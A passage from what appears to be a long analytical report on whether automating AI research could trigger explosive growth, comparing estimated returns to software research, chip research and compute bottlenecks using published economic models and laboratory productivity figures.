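How likely software is to pull ahead depends on its returns to research, r. AI systems don't yet do all of the research, so estimates of r are based on data about human researchers. Epoch AI found that in image recognition, each doubling of the number of researchers went with about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. Efficiency doubled about every nine months, which would mean that the number of researchers doubled about every thirteen months.

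Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4 and adjust it five times to fit a future in which AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Capability | A cheaper training method can also produce a more capable model, which is worth more than extra copies of the old one | 2.8 |
| Work after training | Fine-tuning, prompting and added tools bring further gains | 4 |
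| Compute for experiments | It grew in the past but stays fixed here | 3 |
| Scale of hardware | Each larger scale of computer used to offer new and easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Approaching limits | Returns fall as software improves in the years to 2030 | 1.2 |

Their range, from 0.4 to 3.6, extends a factor of three either side of the central figure. Several steps are each large enough to change the verdict. The capability adjustment doubles r, as a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If a more capable model were worth no more than the equivalent number of copies, the same steps would end at about 0.6, well below the threshold. The last step subtracts 0.5 on the assumption that software improves a thousandfold before AI takes over the research. If AI takes over sooner, software will have improved less and r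 will be higher.

Estimates for other fields are equally mixed. Eth and Davidson list central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints), 1.6 for the data efficiency of systems that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. From this and other evidence, they first put r for AI software at 1 to 4, then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed.

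The strongest criticism of these numbers comes from Epoch AI, which produced much of the data. In their 2025 essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that the historical data are too poor to settle whether r exceeds 1, so experiments are needed. Tadepalli tabulates their estimates of r, which are 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for image recognition (range 0.73 to 2.09).

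The data are poor. Researchers divide one uncertain growth rate by another. A laboratory's staff count includes people who do no research, and the average ability of researchers may change as a field grows. Computing power also grew over the same period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from that growth. A proper experiment would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their results. Only the laboratories could run it on a useful scale, and it would be expensive.

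### How much depends on acceleration

Davidson and Houlden put their estimates into a simulation that holds the number of chips fixed. Research effort combines digital labour L with computing power for experiments C, as R = L^α C^(1−α). With α at 0.5, λ (for duplicated effort) at 0.6 and β at 0.25, the returns r are λα/β, or 1.2. Each doubling of software multiplies the time to the next by 2^(λα(1/r − 1)), or about 0.97, so at these central values the second doubling takes only about 3% less time than the first. The simulation also lowers r steadily as software nears its limit, and r falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance.

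Most of the speed in this central case comes from the jump when AI systems first take over the research. In it, thirty systems replace each researcher, each as able as the person and thinking thirty times as fast. Having thirty times as many workers speeds up research only 2.8 times, because they duplicate each other's work and share the same computing power for experiments. Faster thinking avoids the duplication and multiplies the speed by another 5.5, for a total of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers imply speed-ups of 10 to 28, though one survey had only five respondents. The chosen median is 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

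A year at eight times the usual pace would bring eight years' worth of software progress. Forethought credits software with half of recent AI progress, so this equals four years of overall AI progress. Its simulation gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would fit in more than ten. The three-year result is still possible if r is slightly below 1, but not if the initial jump in speed is small. That jump may well be smaller than researchers imagine, since weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements by then. Forethought calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

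Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) draw a bolder conclusion from Epoch AI's estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way. This requires r to stay high while software improves enormously, whereas in Forethought's simulation r starts falling at once. The paper has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at leading AI companies. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on the argument.

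Chan and colleagues also discuss possible obstacles, including limits on computing power, long training runs, tasks that resist automation and a shortage of data. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers quickly. AI research has some of this advantage and biology has much less, so software for AI research might improve faster than software that depends on slow results from the physical world.

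### Why AI has to take over more tasks and also do them more cheaply

When Davidson and Houlden convert better models into an equivalent number of copies, they assume that enough weak researchers can stand in for a strong one. Tadepalli objects that the standard research equation implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models at OpenAI. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

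He therefore splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all. Efficiency is how much they get done on those tasks per unit of computing power, and it covers doing a task better as well as more cheaply. Research needs all of its tasks, and progress on one only partly makes up for a lack of progress on another. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61. With that value, his formula gives the following amounts of research, as multiples of what the human staff could do alone:

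| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 10 times the human staff | AI labour worth 1,000 times the human staff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 |

If AI systems can do only half of the tasks, a hundredfold increase in their labour raises research from 4.3 to 5.8 times the human level. Because people still have to do the other half, no amount of AI labour could lift the total past 5.9. If AI labour is worth only ten times the human staff, raising AI's share of the tasks from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the same limited labour has to cover more tasks. With fixed chips, that labour can grow only through greater efficiency. Hanson's ems would be an extreme case, with full capability and hardly any further gains in efficiency.

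For a software intelligence explosion, capability and efficiency must each improve fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli gives each its own value of r, and the lower value determines the eventual pace. His figure of 1.07 for AI software is the value for efficiency, and it depends heavily on which of four estimates of efficiency progress he uses. The estimate for running costs alone would give 1.36, and the lowest estimate would give about 0.1.

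Tadepalli bases his capability estimate on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to computing power. He estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, meaning that doubling cumulative research would raise the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research about elevenfold. The same doubling would make AI labour only 2.1 times as plentiful.

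Tadepalli then drew all his inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, only the capability returns did in 37%, only the efficiency returns did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. He warns that the 49% reflects the ranges he chose, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, which is the more robust result. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

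This model is a better test of the software-first view than a single r, since large numbers of mediocre researchers can't make up for missing abilities in it. But the capability estimate assumes that METR's 96 tasks resemble AI research and that difficulty depends only on length. Choosing a promising research direction may take a person an hour and still be harder than a week of routine programming. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments. Because it always leaves some tasks to humans, it describes the approach to full automation better than what would come after.

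### What the laboratories report

AI systems now do a large share of the work in the laboratories that build them, but nearly all the evidence comes from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues give this share as 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August.

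Anthropic got the second figure by sorting its research work into 378 kinds of task, weighting them by the staff time each takes, and rating how far AI had automated each. It used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks count as automated. If 26% were the share of tasks that AI can do in Tadepalli's sense, research could reach at most about 2.2 times what the staff could do alone, even with unlimited AI labour. The comparison is loose because Claude also helps with tasks that it doesn't lead. Still, a rise from 1% to 26% in five months is very fast, and it fits Tadepalli's finding that capability is the less likely bottleneck.

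Other figures come closer to the pace of research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several of them:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Staff whom Anthropic surveyed for its report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, estimated that it made them about four times as productive.
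- When Anthropic compared choices about what to do next in a research project, the same model beat human researchers 64% of the time, against 50% for the Claude models of 2025.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since AI systems can write long programs that nobody needs. OpenAI's figure reflects how much the company values AI labour but doesn't measure what that labour produced. People also tend to misjudge how much a tool helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A year earlier, METR had measured experienced programmers at work and found that AI tools made them less productive.

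Tests of specific skills are also mixed. In the companies' own reports, leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a piece of code run better, but often fail to find the fault in a complicated research program. Chan and colleagues note that even GPT-6, released in September 2026, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can finish in hours or days. Such models could speed up many parts of software research while still leaving people to sort out the failures.

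### Whether the software loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to test whether AI progress would now accelerate without more staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the extra research that a more capable model makes possible, and the extra capability that comes from more efficient software. If the product is greater than 1, progress would accelerate.

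They estimate that the return to research is about 1, because software efficiency and the research effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the common scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The product therefore passes 1 if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

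Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, each point has added about 9%. If it has only doubled, which is METR's highest survey figure, each point has added about 4%. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues say that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

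The gap between 9% and 15% makes the conclusion look more secure than it is. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Anson Ho that software efficiency, counting every kind of improvement, grows tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The loop would then pass the threshold under the fourfold estimate, though still not under METR's survey figures. But OpenAI's hundredfold increase in AI coding suggests that research effort is now growing faster than the calculation assumes. Unless efficiency growth has sped up too, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

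An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last 4 doubled it again. The average would still be 9% a point, but each of the first 12 would have added 6% and each of the last 4 about 19%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. To measure the current effect, a laboratory would have to give otherwise similar teams different models and compare their results.

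Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay there. AI systems can test thousands of ways to make a program run faster, because a computer can time each one. A new model design takes much longer to judge. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which the easily tested parts of the software improve quickly until the other parts limit overall progress. Some parts also have little room to improve. If the code that runs a calculation on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, AI labour can make that code at most twice as fast.

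## The view that hardware research pays more for each unit of effort

A laboratory whose digital workers run short of easy software improvements can move them to chip research. Some economists think chip research would do more for AI progress in the long run, because it has produced much larger gains for the same effort than research in other fields. Their case builds on an older argument about researchers who run on the computers they improve.

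### Researchers who run on the chips they improve

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, expected artificial computer scientists to make computing costs fall faster. He assumed that human researchers halve the cost of computing about every four years. He reasoned that once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the workforce has doubled and the cost should halve every two years. The same money then buys more artificial scientists, who bring the next halving sooner.

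The philosopher Toby Ord describes a simpler version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where digital researchers do all the work of improving chips. Each time chips double in speed, the researchers think twice as fast and need half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so in theory the chips become infinitely fast after four years. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would then break down because progress had become too fast, and *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) remarks that the law would in a sense have predicted its own end.

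Solomonoff's own calculation also included money. He used two equations:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1. x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. The constant A is set so that a community of size 1 doubles x every four years. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all the human computer scientists have, and c reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5, which is less than five times as long as when R is 1.

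Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid, though he thought a hundredfold growth in research capacity was very likely within the 11 years. He worried most about the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so only because engineers kept finding new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

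The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, examined how weakly computing power could depend on knowledge and still become infinite in finite time. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, so that speed grows exponentially with knowledge. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, this gives Moore's law. If computers add it at a pace proportional to their speed, speed becomes infinite in finite time. Moravec called the assumption "surely too optimistic", since a new idea often replaces an old one without adding to it. But total computing power still became infinite in finite time when it grew only as the square of knowledge, for example because better knowledge made computers both faster and more numerous. When it grew only in proportion to knowledge, it remained finite at any given time.

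Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the problem to dx/dt = x^p, where x is computing power. If p is above 1, x reaches infinity in finite time, at 1/(p − 1) if the growth rate starts at 1. That is one unit of time when p = 2, ten when p = 1.1, and a hundred when p = 1.01. Computing power can therefore be on a path to infinity in finite time and still take a very long time to get there.

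All of these models treat chip research as pure thinking. Solomonoff's also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. Ord points out that Moore's law has in fact needed more and more labour and capital, and that engineers can produce a new generation of chips only so fast. A minimum time per doubling is enough to rule out the infinity. If no doubling in the four-year series could take less than six months, chips would improve fourfold every year from the third doubling on, but no faster.

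In a 1999 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Hans Moravec*, the programmer Hal Finney predicted that diminishing returns would set in and that large numbers of computers and people would be inefficient to coordinate. Someone replied that such exercises had a worse problem, because they were trying to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. Economists have since measured how much harder chip research gets.

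### How much harder chip research has become

The best-known measurement seems at first to count against the hardware view. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Transistor density kept growing by about 35% a year while the number of researchers rose, so productivity fell, by 6.8% a year according to an earlier version of the study (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017).

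Of the fields that Bloom and colleagues measured, chips have the mildest diminishing returns. Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in seed breeding, where it declined by about 5% a year, but chips have also made far more progress than anything else in the study. β in the research equation describes how much harder research gets for a given amount of progress. If research productivity in chips falls by 6.8% a year while density grows by 35%, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity fell by 5.1% a year, but overall productivity grew so slowly that β is about 3.1.

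Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short response to an early draft, makes the same point. Chip density had doubled about 25 times under Moore's law since the early 1970s, reaching roughly 32 million times its starting level. The draft estimated that the number of researchers had grown 25-fold. *Must-Read* argues that it is odd to describe this as ideas getting harder to find, since the extra researchers were doubling a density already 32 million times as high. These numbers also give a β of about 0.19. At a β of 0.2, each doubling makes the next only about 15% harder.

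The table shows how much the outcome of Solomonoff's argument depends on these values of β. It assumes that digital researchers do all the work, that their number grows in proportion to the technology they improve, and that the first doubling takes two years.

| Diminishing returns | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0), as in the older argument | 1 year | 6 months | 4 years |
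| Chips (β = 0.2) | 14 months | 8 months | 4.7 years |
| Software (β = 1) | 2 years | 2 years | never |
| Whole economy (β = 3.1) | 8.6 years | 37 years | never |

Allowing for the measured difficulty of chip research adds only about eight months to the four years. Finney was right that returns diminish, but returns to chip research have diminished too slowly to stop the acceleration, so only other obstacles could stop it.

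One weakness of the β estimate is that it relies on transistor density rather than performance per dollar, which determines how many digital workers a budget can run. Even if β were off by a factor of two, chips would still be well ahead of the other fields.

### How chips and software feed each other

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) put these returns into a model of the whole economy. They use a β of about 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general productivity, based on Bloom and colleagues, and about 1 for software, based on Ho and colleagues' study of language models. Two of the four economists, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also wrote Forethought's estimates of a software explosion, so the two bodies of work aren't independent.

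In the model, progress in either chips or software speeds up research on both, because it adds digital workers who can do either kind. Higher economic output also pays for more computers and more research, which raise output further.

Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. To see how the condition works, suppose that the supply of AI labour rises by 1%. In a field where AI does a share f of the research tasks, research effort rises by f%. The field's technology then rises by f/β %, because research with a low β gives more progress for the same effort. AI labour depends on the product of chip performance and software efficiency, so the two gains add up. Leaving out the rest of the economy, the condition is

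f_software/β_software + f_hardware/β_hardware > 1

If the left side is above 1, the original 1% of extra AI labour leads to more than 1% of further AI labour, and the process feeds on itself. With the economists' values, the software term is 1 × f and the hardware term is 5 × f. The thresholds follow directly:

- If AI works only on hardware research, it has to do 20% of the tasks, since 5 × 0.2 = 1.
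- If it does the same share of the tasks in both fields, it has to do about 17%, since f × (1 + 5) = 1.
- If it works only on software, it has to do all of the tasks, and even then it only just reaches the line.

More automation in one field can also make up for less in the other. If AI did 80% of software research, it would need to do only 4% of hardware research to reach the threshold.

Including the rest of the economy adds two smaller terms. AI can do a share of the tasks in producing goods and services, and the extra output buys more computers, which adds 1 × f. AI can also do research that raises general productivity. This adds f/3.1, divided by labour's share of income because a more productive economy also accumulates more machines. With a labour share of about 60%, that term is roughly 0.5 × f. If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the condition becomes f × (5 + 1 + 1 +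 0.5) = 1, so f is about 13%.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the summary that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues wrote for general readers, gives the same figure of 13%. It adds that automating 8% of tasks would already double long-run growth, since the effect gets steeper near the threshold. It also claims that automating a task in hardware research matters about ten times as much as automating one in the production of goods. The paper gives a factor of five, which follows from the terms above.

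In the model, when chips and software share a digital workforce, the ratio of their growth rates moves towards the ratio of their returns, which is 5 to 1 here. Chips would eventually double five times for each doubling of software, although software currently improves faster on most estimates. This would also contradict Hanson's forecast that most software will keep pace with hardware.

### What the six-year simulation assumes

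Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, in which growth becomes infinite within six years. It assumes that AI does all software research from the start, and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. It also assumes that the tasks people still do don't hold back the rest.

With these shares, the software term contributes 1 and hardware research contributes 5 × 0.05, or 0.25. Producing goods adds 0.05 and general research about 0.03, so the total is about 1.33. Automating 5% of hardware research tasks accounts for three quarters of the amount above 1. Without any automation outside software, the total would be exactly 1 and growth would stay exponential.

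The result is still sensitive to the software term because that term is so large. If the returns to software research were 0.6 instead of 1, the total would be about 0.93 and there would be no explosion. The economists warn that even above the threshold, growth that is only slightly explosive could take many decades to run away. They present the six-year figure as a back-of-the-envelope illustration.

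### Returns on a doubling and returns on an extra worker

A return of 5 applies to a doubling of all past research, which is harder in a large field than in a small one. It therefore doesn't mean that an extra researcher achieves five times as much on chips as on software.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people do research on chips and 5,000 do research on AI software. A firm adds 5,000 digital researchers. If they all work on software, research effort there doubles and software improves twice as fast, as long as they don't duplicate each other's work. If they all work on chips, effort and the pace of progress there rise by only 5%. So even if hardware research yields more per unit of effort, software would speed up much more at first. The advantage of chips would appear later, because chip progress slows less as advances accumulate.

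### How much of the return comes from thinking

Past progress in chips also depended on laboratories, test equipment and prototype production lines, all of which became more expensive. Bloom and colleagues convert research spending into "effective" researchers by dividing it by the wage of skilled workers, so spending on laboratory equipment also counts as researchers. The return of 5 is therefore a return on everything that chip research uses, of which digital workers supply only the thinking.

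Forethought adjusts for this by assuming that thinking makes up 60% of what goes into hardware research, which lowers the return from about 5 to about 3. In the example with a two-year first doubling, the time to infinity grows from 4.7 years to a little over 8. The automation threshold rises from 20% to 33% of the thinking for hardware alone, and from 17% to 25% for both fields together. The return on chips would still be well above the return on software.

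Forethought roughly doubles the return, from 3 to about 6, because better chips can also train more capable models. It then lowers the figure to about 4 because ideas get harder to find, and lowers it again, without giving a number, because many experts think current chip technology is nearing its limits. The doubling is the least secure of these steps. It uses the same reasoning as Forethought's capability adjustment for software, so doubts about that adjustment apply here too.

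The 60% is also a guess, and using a fixed share assumes that more thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment. A thousand digital engineers might plan their tests better or simulate some of them. But if each new manufacturing process needs a certain number of physical trials, and the number of laboratories doesn't grow, additional thinking will help less as the digital workforce grows.

### Better designs have to become chips

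A software improvement can reach every chip a firm owns, while a better chip design helps only in chips made and bought after the design is ready. The gain from a new design would therefore arrive gradually even if design and fabrication took no time. The model by Davidson and colleagues includes spending on new computers, but its condition for explosive growth contains no delays.

If software doubles in efficiency, a firm's effective compute doubles too. If chip designers double performance instead, a firm that replaces a fifth of its chips each year and doesn't expand gains only 20% more computing power in the first year. A firm that is expanding quickly gains more. If it doubles its number of chips and all the new ones use the better design, it ends up with three times its original computing power instead of twice, or 50% more than the old design would have given it. Recent growth has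 been fast. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

The benefit from chip research therefore depends on continued heavy spending. In the economists' model, the spending continues because AI raises output and the economy reinvests part of it. If investors pulled back, digital workers could keep producing better designs while their number hardly grew.

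### Whether past returns will last

The β of 0.2 is an average over more than four decades in which transistor density kept growing at nearly the same rate. *Eroom's law strikes again*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, argues that this couldn't go on indefinitely. The post uses "Eroom's law", from "Moore" spelled backwards, to mean the exponential fall in research productivity. It attributes much of the slowdown in the growth of computing power to the rising cost of each advance. If density now grew half as fast for the same growth in research, the return would drop from about 5 to about 2.5.

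Physical limits have more effect on how far chips can improve than on when rapid improvement begins. Forethought expects about a hundredfold gain from present designs, which is between six and seven doublings. If β stayed at 0.2 throughout, digital researchers who needed two years for the first doubling would finish the seventh after about 4.6 years. Returns would probably fall before then, and further progress would depend on new kinds of chip. Solomonoff's worry about undiscovered technologies applies here, because the historical β includes several such changes and nobody can be sure of the next one.

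The software value is even less certain than the one for hardware. Forethought's range for the return to software research runs from 0.4 to 3.6. Keeping the hardware return at 5, this range has very different effects on the two thresholds:

| Return to software research | Threshold for software alone | Threshold for software and hardware together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | out of reach | 19% |
| 1 | 100% | 17% |
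| 1.2 | 83% | 16% |
| 3.6 | 28% | 12% |

Whether software could accelerate by itself depends almost entirely on a number that researchers can't yet measure well. The combined threshold for software and hardware hardly changes with that number, because the hardware term dominates it. The combined threshold is therefore only as reliable as the history of Moore's law.

### What happens if some tasks stay human

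The low thresholds depend most on Davidson and colleagues' assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. Under this assumption, if AI does a fifth of the tasks in chip research, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises research effort about fourfold, and a millionfold increase raises it about sixteenfold. Adding AI labour can keep raising research effort without limit, even though people still do four fifths of the tasks.

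AI labour probably can't substitute for all the work in a chip laboratory. If engineers have to run a physical test before they can settle on a design, more simulations won't replace it. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, AI labour that covers a fifth of the tasks can raise research effort by at most a factor of about 1.8, so 20% automation would bring a one-time gain and no explosion.

The economists agree that such bottlenecks are important. In their summary, they use the term "endogenous dampening" for the way extra AI workers become less and less useful as the remaining human tasks limit output. But they argue that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This could work because, under Tadepalli's formula, the ceiling on research effort rises about sixfold each time AI takes over half of the tasks that people still do.

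With this reply, automating a fixed 17% or 20% of tasks is no longer enough for the hardware view, which now requires AI to keep taking over the work that people still do. In chip research, much of that work involves physical experiments and skills learned on the job, so it may be among the last work that AI takes over.

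## The view that software progress waits for computing power

AI researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments, much as chip designers have to wait for physical tests. To find out whether a new training method is better, a researcher usually has to train one model with it and another without it, then compare the two. A laboratory that gained a million digital researchers but no new chips might soon have far more ideas than it could test. Its software would then improve only about as fast as its computing power allowed.

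Some software improvements also help very large models much more than small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the benefits of these improvements would stop growing too.

### When researchers multiply and chips don't

Experiment compute is the computing power that a laboratory uses to test research ideas, excluding what it uses to run its digital researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to the final training of released models.

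Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y is research effort, K is experiment compute and L is the number of researchers, human or digital. Each equals 1 today. The weight a is the share of research spending that goes to compute if the laboratory divides its budget sensibly. The parameter ρ determines how well one input can replace the other, and σ expresses this as an elasticity of substitution. If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and a shortage of one input eventually limits how much the other can contribute.

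If ρ is negative and K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so Y approaches a^(1/ρ) and can't exceed it. If a is 0.5 and ρ is −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 6. The table gives the pace of research as a multiple of today's, ignoring duplicated work.

| Value of ρ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
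| −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 (σ = 1) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |

The three cases are hard to tell apart with ten times as many researchers, so a laboratory could expand its digital workforce that much without finding out which case it was in.

The ceiling also depends on the value of a. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If that gives compute a weight of two thirds instead of half, the ceilings fall from 5.7 to 2.8 and from 32 to 7.6. But doubling experiment compute doubles the ceiling. A firm could get some of that extra compute without buying chips, because more efficient digital researchers would need fewer chips to run on, leaving more for experiments.

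Even if the pace of research has a ceiling, software can still get well ahead of hardware. Suppose that software efficiency now triples each year, that β is 1 and that the supply of chips is fixed. If research jumps at once to a ceiling of 5.7 times today's pace, software will be about 7 times as efficient after one year, 13 times after two and 20 times after three. Because the pace of research can't rise any further, efficiency grows by the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Growth in the third year is only about 46%, slightly below the recent 49% annual growth in chip performance per dollar. If the ceiling is 32 times today's pace, software becomes about 107 times as efficient in three years, but growth in the third year still falls to about 49%.

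A software explosion can fail even without a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden's simulation sets ρ to 0 and gives researchers and compute equal weight, which makes r 1.2. If researchers have a weight of only one third and the other values stay the same, r is 0.8 and progress slows down.

### What hiring and computing budgets show

Nobody has measured ρ by giving research teams different amounts of compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) instead inferred σ from the choices of four AI companies. They first worked out the conditions for an explosion with fixed chips. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, and if σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the researchers' weight must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, improvements would have to get easier to find as software advances, which they consider implausible because human researchers could then cause an explosion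 by themselves.

Their method relies on prices. When wages rise relative to the cost of computing, a company has a reason to use more compute per researcher. If compute is a good substitute for researchers, the company will increase that ratio a lot. σ is the percentage increase in compute per researcher that follows a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of computing.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, and compute per researcher grew even faster than the relative price fell. Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, so a doubling of wages relative to the price of compute is associated with about six times as much compute per researcher. On this estimate, additional digital researchers could make up for a fixed supply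 of chips.

In the baseline, a given amount of compute is equally useful to research in 2014 and in 2024. But as leading models grow, a test on a tiny model may reveal less about them. So in their second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. The models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. With this change, they estimate σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and experiments have to increase together, and extra researchers alone add nothing.

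The second estimate is less extreme once its uncertainty is included. Its standard error is 0.42 when Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in the data, so a σ of 0.7 is still just about compatible with it. With equal weights, that value would allow research to reach about six times today's pace.

The data are weak for both versions. Staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees. Good wage data exist only for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, so most other wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The measure of research compute is the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went to experiments would make the ratio nine to one rather than one to three. Using the wrong ratio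 wouldn't change σ if the true ratio stayed constant, because the method uses only changes over time. If the true ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong.

The fixed ratio is especially hard to reconcile with the second version, because it makes the number of frontier experiments in the data constant. Whitfill and Wu's own figures show staff at OpenAI and Anthropic growing two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. The companies would have had no reason to hire if researchers were useful only alongside more experiments.

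If the baseline were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change σ, but it moves the estimate from 2.58 to about zero. The baseline also drops to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They call this result qualitatively similar, although it is below 1 rather than above it. In practice the difference is small, because with equal weights a σ of 0.89 still lets research speed up about 300 times.

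Neither estimate seems strong enough to decide the question. In 2026 Whitfill and Wu, writing with Cunningham and colleagues, called their own findings inconclusive. They suggested that laboratories ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Such a survey would be cheap, though managers might guess badly.

### Improvements that need large models

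Even if researchers could test ideas with little computing power, some ideas would still help only in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a group at MIT, investigates an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of training language models between 2012 and 2023.

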